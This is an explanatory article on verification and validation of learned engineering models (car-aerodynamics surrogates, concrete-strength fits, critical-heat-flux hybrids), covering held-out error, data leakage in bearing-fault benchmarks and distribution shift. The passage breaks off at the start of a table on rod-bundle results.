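# Verification and validation of data-driven models in engineering: why low test-set error does not establish physical validity

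## What do verification and validation mean for a model learned from data?

A data-driven model, or learned model, is one whose relation between inputs and outputs comes from fitting to data rather than from physical law. Engineers use such models to predict the drag of a car, the strength of a concrete mix or the point at which boiling water stops cooling a reactor's fuel. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that engineers have worked with data-driven models for over a century. The older ones were mostly short empirical formulas with a few fitted constants, while a modern neural network can have millions of them.

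Trust in an engineering computer model usually rests on two checks, verification and validation. Engineers verify a model by checking that they have built and solved it correctly according to its mathematical specification. They validate it by comparing it with independent measurements to find out whether it represents reality well enough for a stated use. Both checks were developed for simulators, which are programs that solve physical equations numerically, and both need some rethinking when a model isn't based on such equations.

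### Three kinds of learned model

A surrogate is a learned model that imitates a simulator with much less computation. That saving is the reason for having one, since a simulation of the air flow around a car takes an average of 20 hours on 1,000 processor cores (*PMRT*, 2025). *Faster by Design* (Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate that IBM Research built with the race-car maker Dallara. The team trained a neural network on 625 flow simulations of a Le Mans prototype, covering six combinations of ride height, pitch, yaw, roll and steering. The network predicts pressure and friction over the car's surface from its shape, and adding these up gives drag and downforce. Its drag figures differed from the simulator's by 0.6% on average. The team could then test a range of angles for the rear diffuser, the upward-sloping end of the underfloor, in seconds on one graphics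 processor, where the simulator would have needed tens of thousands of core-hours.

A hybrid model keeps a physical or empirical model and adds a learned part to it. Nuclear engineers have built several for critical heat flux, the heat flow per unit area beyond which boiling no longer cools a surface effectively and its temperature can climb steeply. The conventional tools are empirical formulas and lookup tables. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) describes hybrids in which the learned part predicts the formula's error, so that

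predicted heat flux = value from the formula + learned correction.

The correction is learned from the difference between the formula's predictions and measurements of critical heat flux. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has released 24,579 such measurements. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies learned corrections to two long-established formulas, those of Biasi and Bowring, and compares the results with a learned model that uses no formula. Engineers want accuracy more than speed here, since the formulas are already quick to evaluate.

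Other models learn directly from experiments, usually because nobody has a usable theory. For example, modern concrete mixes replace part of the cement with fly ash or slag, and engineers still explore how the ingredients affect strength largely by trial and error. In *BOxCrete*, Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) cast 123 mortar and concrete mixes in one laboratory, crushed samples at ages from 1 to 28 days, and fitted a statistical model to the 533 resulting strengths. The model's typical error on concrete mixes left out of the fitting was about 0.7 ksi (5 MPa), in a dataset where strengths range from below 1 to 16 ksi.

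### Verification and validation of simulators

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed its first committee on verification and validation in 2001 and approved its first guide, for solid mechanics, in 2006 (*Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics*, 2020). Standards for other fields followed, and their vocabularies needed reconciling, so in December 2022 ASME set out common definitions in the standard VVUQ 1, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation*.

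ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching modules that cites VVUQ 1, defines verification as assessing the accuracy of the numerical solution relative to the exact solution of the mathematical model. This includes checking the program for errors and estimating the numerical error in a particular result. Validation assesses the accuracy of the simulation relative to experimental measurements of the real system. ASME warns that systems engineers use the same two words differently. A well-known shorthand, as worded in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), is that verification is "solving the equations correctly" and validation is "solving the correct equations". *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) credits the shorthand to the engineer Patrick Roache.

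A simple beam shows why both verification and validation are necessary. If a beam of length L is fixed at one end and carries a load P at the other, the textbook formula for the deflection of the loaded end is PL³/(3EI), where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. A program that returns this value to ten digits passes verification. But the formula ignores shear, the tendency of neighbouring slices of the beam to slide past each other. In a rectangular steel beam ten times as long as it is deep, shear adds less than 1% to the deflection. In a beam only twice as long as it is deep, it adds about 20%. Only a comparison with a real beam or a better theory would reveal this error, because the program solves its equation correctly.

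The same beam example shows how calibration differs from validation. Calibration means adjusting a model's uncertain inputs or parameters so that its output fits measurements. An engineer with test data from the short beam could lower E by about a sixth, and the formula would then match those data exactly but overstate the long beam's deflection by nearly a fifth. A good fit after calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, so Jakeman and colleagues require validation data that were not used for calibration or training.

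A model's accuracy has to be judged on the quantity of interest, which is the output on which the engineering decision depends, such as peak stress or drag. Developers may score the model on a different output. Thumiger and colleagues compared four networks on the race car. The share of the variation in surface pressure that each network reproduced was similar, ranging from 96.8% to 98.7%, but their errors in drag ranged from 4.0% down to 0.6%.

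The context of use is a statement of the question a model answers, how engineers use the answer and what else supports the decision. Dallara wrote part of such a statement in advance by setting two limits on the error in drag for each part of the car, a looser one for trying out design concepts and a stricter one for replacing the simulator in some phases of design. The surrogate met the looser limit on all 20 parts and the stricter limit on 18, so it was accurate enough for trying out concepts but not entirely for replacing the simulator. The conditions of use matter as much as the size of the error. In ASME's example, planners who want a traffic model for rush hour should validate it with rush-hour data, since a match on a quiet Sunday morning would be little help.

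### When there are no equations to solve

Jakeman and colleagues describe building a simulator as deduction and building a learned model as induction. The developer of a simulator derives equations from conservation laws and known material properties, then writes a program to solve the equations. The developer of a learned model collects pairs of inputs and outputs, chooses a flexible function, and adjusts it until its outputs match the data. The relations the model learns this way may not be causal.

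Developers of a simulator use data late, to calibrate a few parameters or to validate the result. A learned model depends on data from the start, so developers must first establish that the data are credible, according to Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate*. Jakeman and colleagues treat the data as taking the place that the governing equations have in a simulator. If a simulator's equations leave out shear, validation ought to expose the omission. Leaving short beams out of a learned model's training data is the same kind of omission, so validation has to include checking whether the data represent the conditions in which engineers will use the model.

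How much remains of "solving the equations correctly" depends on the kind of model. A surrogate does have equations behind it, namely the simulator's, and a comparison with fresh simulator runs is close in spirit to verification. It is not validation, because no measurement enters into it. The total error has two parts:

surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulator) + (simulator − reality).

The usual test covers only the first bracket, the surrogate's error relative to the simulator. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared surrogates on a collection of 8,150 simulated cars. The simulations took more than three million processor hours, while the leading surrogates need around 30 milliseconds per car. Each surrogate was scored on 1,154 cars it had not seen in training, and the paper states that these scores measure surrogate error only. The simulator itself deviates from wind-tunnel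 measurements by up to 3% for one body style and up to 5% for the other two, and a surrogate that matched the simulator perfectly would reproduce that deviation.

In a hybrid model, engineers can still check the formula by itself, but the learned correction has no specification beyond the data used to fit it. The concrete model has no equations of concrete strength to solve, so verification can only check that the program carries out the fitting procedure as intended. Confidence in the model's predictions must therefore rest almost entirely on the measurements and on validation.

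Calibration still applies to learned models, though it is easy to confuse with training. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learned model of a Greenland glacier. Training adjusts the network's weights until it reproduces simulated ice flow. Calibration then keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an input, the unknown friction under the ice, until the output matches the observed speed of the glacier's surface. Validation needs a further set of observations, such as measurements of how fast the line where the glacier begins to float has moved.

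Kaizer, who chairs ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, sees a less deep contrast between the two families of models. He proposes a single framework for judging both, in which a physics-based model is a special case of a data-driven one where engineers know more than the present data reveal. This view has considerable merit, because simulators contain many fitted parts. For example, the simulator behind the race-car surrogate contains a turbulence model that Dallara's engineers customised "for correlation purposes", which in motorsport normally means to make simulation agree better with measurement. But the extra knowledge in a physics-based model is still crucial when a design goes beyond familiar conditions. Conservation of mass holds even in conditions that nobody has tested, while a fitted function offers no comparable assurance there unless its developers have built some physics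 into it.

### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers of learned models usually divide their data into training, tuning and test sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, typically by minimising the average squared difference between predictions and data. They use the tuning set to choose settings that the fitting does not determine, such as network size or when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it to measure the model's average error, called the held-out error. People cite this number most often when they recommend a learned model.

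Dividing the data keeps developers from judging a model by the data used to build it. A sufficiently flexible model can match its training data closely, including the noise, and still predict badly. Error on the tuning set is a better guide at first, but a developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the best has in effect fitted the settings to that set. Only data used for neither training nor tuning give an unbiased estimate of the model's error on new cases of the same kind.

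In machine learning, the data used to tune a model are called the "validation set". Tuning is part of building the model, so it does not validate the model in the engineering sense, and for a surrogate the set contains no measurements of the real system. "Cross-validation", in which developers hold back different portions of the training data in turn, also has a misleading name. Jakeman and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from validation because it estimates accuracy on data that resemble the training data, whereas validation determines whether a model is acceptable for its purpose.

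Even within machine learning, "validation" is used inconsistently. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on learned models for medical imaging. The term meant tuning alone in 118 of them, testing alone in 74, and both in 9. There seems to be no comparable count for engineering, but usage varies there too. Elrefaie and colleagues use "validation" for designs held back during development, while Baten and colleagues call the 12 concrete mixes kept for the final test both a "validation set" and a "testing set". A reader who confuses these meanings may take a tuning score for a test result, or a test result for proof that the model fits the real world.

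The concrete mixes also show that verification and validation are not always sharply separated. Their strengths are real measurements, so the comparison goes further towards validation than any test of a surrogate against its simulator. But the 12 mixes came from the same laboratory as the training mixes, and Baten and colleagues stress that concrete depends on local materials, so no recipe suits every region. The result is good evidence about more mixes from that laboratory, but much weaker evidence about a bridge deck poured elsewhere with different cement and sand.

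Engineers want a model to be physically valid, meaning that it agrees with the real system closely enough for the context of use throughout the application domain, the full range of conditions in which they will use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) says that this takes more than good predictions on historical data, and that the effort should grow with the consequences of using the model. A rough surrogate that helps a designer choose which shapes to simulate properly may need little beyond its test score, because the simulator will catch its mistakes. A model that sets a reactor's safety margin has no such check unless someone adds one. The question is therefore what engineers need besides a low held-out error before they can base a design on the model.

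## What does held-out error measure, and when is it misleadingly low?

Held-out error estimates a model's average error on new cases from the same source as its test data. It can be misleadingly low when large errors are too rare to raise the average much, or when the test cases are so similar to the training cases that they provide little evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

### Expected error and its estimate

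Suppose that each case an engineer might meet consists of inputs x, such as the shape of a car, and a true output y, such as its drag. Let P be the probability distribution from which these cases come. A loss L measures how wrong the model's prediction f(x) is. It could be the percentage error, or simply 1 if the error exceeds a tolerance and 0 if it does not. The expected error is the average loss over all the cases that P can produce, weighted by how often they occur:

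R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)].

Nobody knows P exactly, so nobody can compute R(f). The held-out error estimates it by averaging the loss over n test cases:

R̂(f) = [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n.

Held-out error is a good estimate of R(f), the model's expected error on cases drawn from a distribution P, if the test cases and future cases are independent draws from P and the developers did not use the test cases to build the model. It is then correct on average, and it varies less around the true value as the number of test cases n grows. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, point out that real data often violate the first assumption. For a surrogate, P is usually just the developers' plan for choosing which simulations to run. If the cases met in use come from a different distribution (distribution shift), R(f) does not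 describe the model's error on them, however large the test set is.

Even when the assumption holds, a test set of limited size leaves some uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, puts a limit on it. Let p be the true share of cases in which the model's error exceeds the tolerance, and p̂ the share in the test set. For any margin ε,

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

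Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,200 test cases. If 60 of the 1,200 cases (5%) fall outside tolerance, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true share is between about 1% and 9%. The inequality is conservative because it holds for every distribution and every model. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of at most 2.8 points. With both methods, halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

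Many engineering test sets are far smaller. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) gives the example of a dataset with 40 samples, where holding out 10% gives a test set of four. Hoeffding's margin is then 68 percentage points, so the test barely narrows down the failure rate. Elrefaie and colleagues consider 50 held-out car shapes enough for only a coarse estimate of expected error, and the margin for 50 samples is 19 points. It is 4 points for the 1,154 test cars in their own benchmark.

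The calculation also holds only if the developers chose the model before looking at the test set. If they compare 50 models on the same 1,200 cases and keep the best, the margin that covers all 50 at once grows from 3.9 to 5.6 points.

A test without any failures allows a tighter bound. A model with failure rate p passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 1,200 cases the bound is 0.25%, so a model that passed them all could still fail about 25 times in the next 10,000. Safety-critical design often requires much lower failure rates than a test set of this size can demonstrate.

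### What an average leaves out

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to losses with a known upper limit. It works for the share of cases outside tolerance but gives no guarantee for mean percentage error, because the error on a single case could be arbitrarily large.

Suppose a surrogate's drag prediction is off by 1.5% in 99.5% of cases and by 100% in the other 0.5%. Its mean error is

0.995 × 1.5% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 2%.

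A surrogate that was off by exactly 2% every time would have the same mean error. A 5% safety margin would cover all of its errors, but the same margin would fail for one design in 200 with the uneven surrogate. The root-mean-square error is 7.2% for the uneven surrogate and 2% for the steady one, because squaring errors before averaging gives large ones more weight. But no formula can account for bad cases that are missing from the test set. A random test set of 100 cases has a 61% chance of containing no bad cases, and the uneven surrogate's mean error would then be 1.5%.

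Averaging errors over space can also make the test error misleadingly low. A surrogate for fluid flow may predict the pressure at millions of points, and developers usually condense the errors at these points into one number. *Where the Error Lives* (2026) examines neural networks that predict pressure in a fluid-filled cavity with a solid body inside. It warns that a global error measure can overstate how well a surrogate captures the physics near objects, and recommends checking each region separately before such predictions replace validated simulation. Errors at the body's surface matter because the pressure there determines the force on the body, but most of the points in the average may lie elsewhere.

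In fault detection, a model can be highly accurate and still miss every fault. If 99% of the bearings in a plant are healthy, a program that calls every bearing healthy is 99% accurate. Vieira and colleagues therefore score models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen faulty case a higher fault score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the proportion of faulty cases.

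### When test cases are near-copies of training cases

Even a well-chosen error measure can give a misleadingly low value if the test cases are not independent of the training data. Vieira and colleagues define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target output, caused by flaws in collecting, sampling or preprocessing the data. This relationship lowers the test error but is absent in real use. They cite a review that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

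Some leaks come from processing the data before setting the test cases aside. A developer who rescales the inputs using the range of the whole dataset, or uses the whole dataset to select the most useful inputs, has already used the test set. Other leaks come from splitting related data at random. If a laboratory measures the same specimen many times, or a developer cuts one long recording into short pieces, a random split leaves almost every test case with a closely related case in the training set, and a model can score well by memorizing that case.

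*An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) describes a case of misleadingly low held-out error in a surrogate for Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. The simulations formed sequences in which each run differed from the one before in only one of seven inputs. The surrogate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the runs. Developers can test such a model without a separate test set by predicting each run using only the trees that were not fitted to it. On this test, the surrogate explained 94.9% to 99.98% of the variation in each output.

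According to the paper, these figures are optimistic because a tree that had not been trained on a given run had almost always been trained on a neighbouring run that differed in one input. A stricter test left out whole sequences. The same 160 combinations of inputs recurred in all eight parts of the study, so each sequence had to be left out of all eight parts together to keep identical inputs from appearing in both the training and test data. The surrogate still worked on unseen sequences, but unevenly, losing the most accuracy on gas exchange, which depends on several inputs jointly.

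### Bearing-fault diagnosis

Some of the clearest measurements of leakage come from studies of rolling bearings, in which balls or rollers run between an inner and an outer ring. A pit in a ring or ball causes a small shock whenever another part rolls over it. Researchers train models to recognise the type of fault from the vibrations that a sensor on the machine records.

The most widely used data on bearing faults come from Case Western Reserve University, where researchers cut pits of several sizes into bearings and ran each bearing in an electric motor at four loads. Each recording lasts about ten seconds, and developers split it into short segments that often overlap, so they get many segments from only about 20 bearings.

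Many developers divide the segments at random. Others train a model at one load and test it at another, but the university used the same damaged bearings at every load, so a model can still do well by recognising individual bearings.

Hendriks (2021), in *Vibrations-Based Machine Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. He trained four types of neural network, two of them with two kinds of input, to distinguish seven conditions: no fault, or a fault in the inner ring, outer ring or ball of the bearing at either end of the motor. In one set of tests he trained the networks at one load and tested them at another, and in a second set he trained them on faults of one size (pits of 0.007, 0.014 or 0.021 inches) and tested them on another. Each pit size was in a different bearing, so in the second set no damaged bearing appeared in both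 the training and test data.

Average accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 95.0% across loads and from 36.2% to 53.1% across bearings, depending on the network and its input. ResNet, an image-recognition network, was the most accurate in both sets of tests. In *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022) concluded that the usual test lets networks learn features of specific bearings, which may not help with different ones.

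Leakage probably does not account for the whole fall, because in the tests across bearings the network learned each fault from a single bearing and then had to recognise a pit of a different size. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, tested the effect of training on fewer bearings. A smaller ResNet had an average AUROC of 0.91 when trained on two thirds of the damaged bearings and tested on the rest, but 0.80 when trained on one third. When they used two thirds of the bearings but only half of each recording, which gave the same amount of training data as one third of the bearings, the AUROC was 0.90. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from having fewer different bearings.

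Rosa and colleagues noticed a leak that Hendriks had not removed. The dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, which appeared in both his training and test data. Even the 53.1% may therefore somewhat overstate the model's performance.

Other comparisons used a random split as the baseline. Rosa and colleagues report that a simple statistical classifier trained by Abburi and colleagues was 85.8% accurate with a random split, but 69.5% accurate when trained on faults at one end of the motor and tested on different bearings at the other end. In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) applied six common methods to data from McMaster and Paderborn universities and found that the choice among three ways of splitting the data could lower accuracy by more than 40%.

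In all these comparisons, changing the split also changed the training data. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only its test set. They used the Case Western data and datasets from the universities of Ottawa and Paderborn. The table shows the average AUROC of networks given the raw vibration signal.

| Data | New bearings | Training bearings under changed conditions | Repeat recordings of training bearings | Unused ends of training recordings |
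|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 0.87 | 0.90 | – | 1.00 |
| Paderborn | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Case Western | 0.63 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The Paderborn networks did little better than guessing on new bearings but were almost perfect on repeat recordings of bearings they had trained on. Both results came from the same networks, so poorer training cannot explain the difference. The Ottawa figure for changed conditions rose only slightly, but in that test only the recordings of severe faults came from training bearings.

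Leakage can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. On new Paderborn bearings, networks scored much higher with a processed form of the signal called the envelope spectrum (0.77) than with the raw signal (0.54). On repeat recordings, both scored 0.99 or more, so a developer using that test would have had little reason to prefer either.

Vieira and colleagues show the same danger with simulated bearings. They gave each bearing three measurements related to its condition and one strong signature unrelated to it. No method could diagnose new bearings from the three useful measurements with more than 90.3% accuracy. A logistic regression exceeded this limit when the test included bearings from the training set, because it had memorised their signatures. A small decision tree did better than the regression on new bearings once the training set contained at least four bearings.

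Models can do well when tested on bearings that were not used in training. After tuning, the best network for the Ottawa data averaged an AUROC of 0.93 over 100 different splits by bearing. On the Case Western data, a random forest using standard vibration measurements reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best network. A few studies of the Paderborn data, including the one that introduced them, also report strong results with separate bearings, with accuracy as high as 98.3%, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce those results.

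Keeping each recording whole removes only part of the leakage. Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, assigned complete recordings to training or testing before cutting them into segments. They scored models by macro-F1, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms and gives each type of fault equal weight. Their best network scored a perfect 1.00 across loads in the Case Western data, where training and test recordings share bearings. The best score was 0.51 on Case Western faults of a size absent from the training data, and hence in different bearings, and 0.36 on held-out Paderborn bearings.

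Studies still commonly test models on bearings that also appear in the training data. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 that trained and tested models on a single dataset. Eight divided the data at random, nine divided it by operating condition and one did not explain its method. Sixteen reported results of 98% or better. Wheat and colleagues reviewed 55 earlier papers on the Paderborn data. They judged ten likely to be affected by leakage and found that six dealt with it properly. The other 39 were in neither group.

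When test samples share an origin, the test set is also effectively smaller than its sample count. In the main Ottawa experiments, a test set had up to 240 one-second segments, but these came from 24 recordings of eight bearings. With 240 independent cases, Hoeffding's margin would be about 9 percentage points. If the model tends to get all the segments from a bearing right or all of them wrong, the effective number of independent cases is closer to eight, for which the margin is 48 points.

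### Dense parameter sweeps

Simulations can be near-copies of each other too, even if no two have the same inputs. *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (Roohi, 2026) discusses surrogates for gases so thin that molecules travel a distance comparable to the size of the device between collisions. The standard simulation method follows a random sample of molecules, and one three-dimensional case can take thousands of processor hours. Developers typically run a few hundred cases, changing quantities such as pressure or wall temperature in small steps, and train a surrogate on the results.

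If developers then pick test cases at random, most of the test cases lie between very similar training cases. Roohi calls this the most common flaw in evaluating such surrogates. The test measures how well the surrogate interpolates between near-duplicates, but engineers usually want a surrogate to explore new designs or unusual operating conditions. Roohi recommends reporting separate errors for interpolation inside the range, extrapolation to extreme values of each parameter and, where relevant, new geometries. In surrogates from Roohi's own group, the extrapolation error is routinely several times the interpolation error.

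A random split is the right test for some uses. For example, an engineer who adjusts the ride height of a known race car within the simulated range needs to know the interpolation error, which a random split measures. But it is a mistake to quote that error as evidence of the model's accuracy on a new car.

A low interpolation error may also mean only that the problem is easy. Roohi notes that where the flow changes smoothly with the parameters, a linear model or a Gaussian process (a statistical method of smooth interpolation) can match a deep network with a fraction of the computation. The simulations also contain random error. If a surrogate's error appears smaller than the noise in its training data, Roohi wants developers to repeat some of the simulations before they treat that error as a measure of physical accuracy.

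Roohi's checklist for reporting such studies has eight items:

- **Data:** the simulator, its physical assumptions, the range of parameters, the number of runs and the noise level.
- **Split:** interpolation and extrapolation errors, with an acknowledgement of how strongly neighbouring cases are correlated.
- **Physical constraints:** for each property, such as conservation of mass, whether the model's structure guarantees it, the training only encourages it, or the developers merely checked it afterwards. The measured violations belong in the report in every case.
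- **Baselines:** a comparison with the strongest cheap alternative.
- **Uncertainty:** how the model estimates its own uncertainty, and a check of those estimates outside the training range.
- **Cost:** the full cost of data and training, and the number of predictions after which the surrogate becomes cheaper than simulation.
- **Experimental support:** whether the evidence compares the surrogate with its simulator, the simulator with experiments, or the surrogate with experiments.
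- **Reproducibility:** code, random seeds, splits, trained weights, and the data or the means to generate them.

The checklist appears in an opinion article, and some of its examples are recent preprints from the author's group. But its advice on splitting data agrees with the bearing experiments.

### Splits that match the intended use

Vieira and colleagues argue that the train-test split should match how engineers will use the model. If a plant will replace its bearings during maintenance, all recordings of one bearing belong on the same side of the split. If the model will monitor other machines, developers should hold out whole machines, and if a model of concrete is meant for other regions, they should test it on data from other laboratories. If a factory doesn't know which bearing produced which recording, developers can split by sensor. However, a sensor may also pick up vibrations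 from neighbouring bearings, so holding out groups of nearby sensors is safer.

Recent datasets for flow surrogates come with several ready-made splits. *AeroZoo* (2026) provides 22, including random splits, splits that hold out a family of shapes or a type of enclosure, and splits by Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity in a flow. A program assigns cases by geometry, so the same shape never appears in both training and test data. Difficulty varies so much between splits that the paper advises comparing models only on the same one. Developers also have to keep the splits separate during tuning, because the test sets for the shape families together cover every case, so a case used for tuning in one split is a test case in another.

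*Ground-Wing* (2026), a dataset of simulated wings flying close to the ground, offers two alternatives to its standard split of 174 wings. The first fills half of the tuning and test sets with the wings whose drag is furthest from the average, and requires developers to retrain their models. The second keeps the trained models and tests them on 80 simulations of 20 additional wings, whose cross-sections do not appear in the training data. Like the experiments of Vieira and colleagues, the second alternative changes only the test set, so any difference in error comes from the test cases.

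Extrapolation is harder to define when a design has many parameters, because a design can be unusual in combination without being extreme in any one of them. *Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations* (2026) handles this by measuring how far each design lies from the centre of the dataset:

r = √[(1/20) Σ ((xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ)²].

Here xⱼ is one of 20 design parameters, mⱼ is its median and sⱼ is its interquartile range. The training designs come from the 60% nearest the centre and the test designs from the 20% furthest out. The study leaves out the designs in between so that no test design is right next to a training design. It also uses a random split to measure interpolation error for comparison.

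Stricter splits leave fewer groups for training. In the bearing experiments, models improved as the number of different training bearings grew, so a model that developers retrain on all their bearings after the test may do better than its test score suggests. There may also be very few groups to hold out. A dataset from three laboratories allows only three tests on a new laboratory, however many specimens each laboratory measured.

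Even the best split draws only on the data that developers have. The Ottawa bearings all ran at one load and one speed, so no split of those recordings can show how a model performs at another speed. The concrete data come from a single laboratory, so developers can hold out mixes but not a laboratory. Splitting by specimen also does not remove a flaw shared across specimens. Vieira and colleagues give the example of recordings in which every faulty bearing, but no healthy one, has electrical or mechanical interference. A model could learn to detect the interference, pass a test on new bearings from the same rig, and fail on a machine without it.

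## What happens when the model meets a new kind of case?

A learned model's error usually rises on cases that differ from its training and test data, and the original test cannot show by how much. But the formula it would replace often gets worse on those cases too, so the model can lose much of its accuracy and still be the better choice.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

The mildest shift changes only how often familiar cases occur. Suppose a surrogate's drag error averages 1% for saloon cars and 6% for vans, and 90% of the test cases are saloons. Its expected error is

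0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%.

A manufacturer whose designs are 80% vans would see an average error of 5%, even though the surrogate's accuracy on each type is unchanged. If developers report the error for each type separately, users can calculate the average error for their own mix of designs.

A case can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Suppose the training data for a boiling model include high pressure with slow flow and low pressure with fast flow. A case with high pressure and fast flow is within the range of each input, but nothing like it appears in the data. Engineers can detect such cases by checking whether they fall outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. The hull can still contain large empty areas, so it is also useful to measure the distance from a new case to the nearest training case.

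Training data do not constrain a model's predictions for inputs outside the training range. Verrinder and Markham (2026), in *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, trained a neural network on simulations of a semiconductor laser. They varied 12 design parameters, including the total thickness of the layers that guide the light, which ranged from 20 to 500 nanometres. On 750 held-out designs, the network's predictions of how much light is lost inside the laser were off by 1.65% on average. They then took one design and increased the thickness to 1,000 nanometres. Beyond 500 nanometres, the network's predictions moved away from the simulator's, and it even got the direction of the trend in lost light wrong. They tested only one parameter in this sweep, starting from one design, and the error may grow faster or more slowly when other parameters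 leave their range.

A shift is hardest to notice when an input keeps its name and usual values but changes its physical meaning. A model of concrete strength may take the mass of fly ash as an input, but ash from another power station can react differently, so the same number now refers to a different material. Comparing the new inputs with the training inputs would not reveal the problem, because the numbers look the same. Only new strength measurements or knowledge of the chemistry would reveal it.

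These shifts often occur together. Engineers can also cause them by using the model, for instance when an optimiser selects designs whose drag the model underestimates.

### A bound on error in a new domain

The best-known mathematical result on this problem comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to models that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a part will fail. Let R_S(f) be the share of wrong answers that model f gives in the source domain, where the training data come from, and R_T(f) the share in the target domain, where engineers will use it. Let H be the set of all models that the developers could have fitted, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. Then every model f in H satisfies

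R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + D + λ.

D measures how different the two domains are for models of this type. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. D is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of models. λ is the lowest total error, R_S(g) + R_T(g), that any single model g in H can achieve.

The proof is short. Let g be the model that achieves λ. In the target domain, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. By the definition of D, the share of target cases on which they disagree is at most D more than the share of source cases. And on a source case they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Putting these steps together gives

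R_T(f) ≤ R_T(g) + R_S(f) + R_S(g) + D,

which is the bound, since R_S(g) + R_T(g) = λ.

Engineers can estimate R_S(f) from an ordinary test set, but they can rarely compute the other two terms. λ depends on the true outputs in the target domain, and an engineer with enough measurements there to estimate it could measure the model's error directly. D depends only on inputs, but estimating it requires a representative sample of future cases and a search over all pairs of models. The resulting bound may also be useless for a flexible network. If the source and target inputs do not overlap, two networks can give the same output on every source case and different outputs on every target case. D is then 1, and the bound does not rule out an error on every target case. Later versions of the bound cover numerical predictions such as drag, but have the same difficulty.

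The bound still helps explain why similar inputs are not enough. If the same inputs lead to different outputs in the two domains, as with the fly ash, no single model can be right in both, so λ is large even if D is zero.

### From tubes to rod bundles

A recent study of critical heat flux, the limit beyond which boiling no longer cools a surface effectively, shows several of these shifts at once. A surface can reach this limit in two ways. If the flow is mostly liquid, as in a pressurised water reactor, a film of steam forms on the hot surface and insulates it. If the flow is mostly steam, as in a boiling water reactor, the thin film of liquid left on the surface dries out.

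Most measurements come from single heated tubes, but reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between them. Water mixes between neighbouring channels, the grids that hold the rods disturb the flow, and some rods run hotter than others. Earlier tests of learned models revealed little about these effects. In *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested their models on 2,458 held-out tube measurements and 224 from a separate series of tube experiments. Only 66 of the 2,458 and none of the 224 were outside the convex hull of the training data.

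In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) took models developed on tube data and tested them on rod bundles without retraining. They used 90% of 24,320 tube measurements for training, 5% for tuning and 5% for testing. One type of model predicts critical heat flux directly. The other two are hybrids, one correcting the Bowring formula and the other correcting the standard Groeneveld lookup table, which was compiled from tube experiments.

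Each type has two versions. The local version uses the channel diameter, pressure, flow rate per unit area and quality (roughly the share of the flow that is steam) at the point of interest. The semilocal version also uses the channel's heated length, which gives some information about what happened to the water upstream. This helps in a tube, but the link between length and upstream conditions may be different in a bundle, where water moves between channels. The local version therefore seemed likely to transfer better.

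The bundle data come from a collection published in 1982 and cover square arrays of 3×3 to 5×5 electrically heated or similar test rods. The program CTF computed the flow in each channel. It failed to converge in 72 of 4,935 cases, leaving 4,863 for the comparison. Most of the failures were at low flow rates, where the comparison is missing about a quarter of the cases.

| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle cases with error above 25% |
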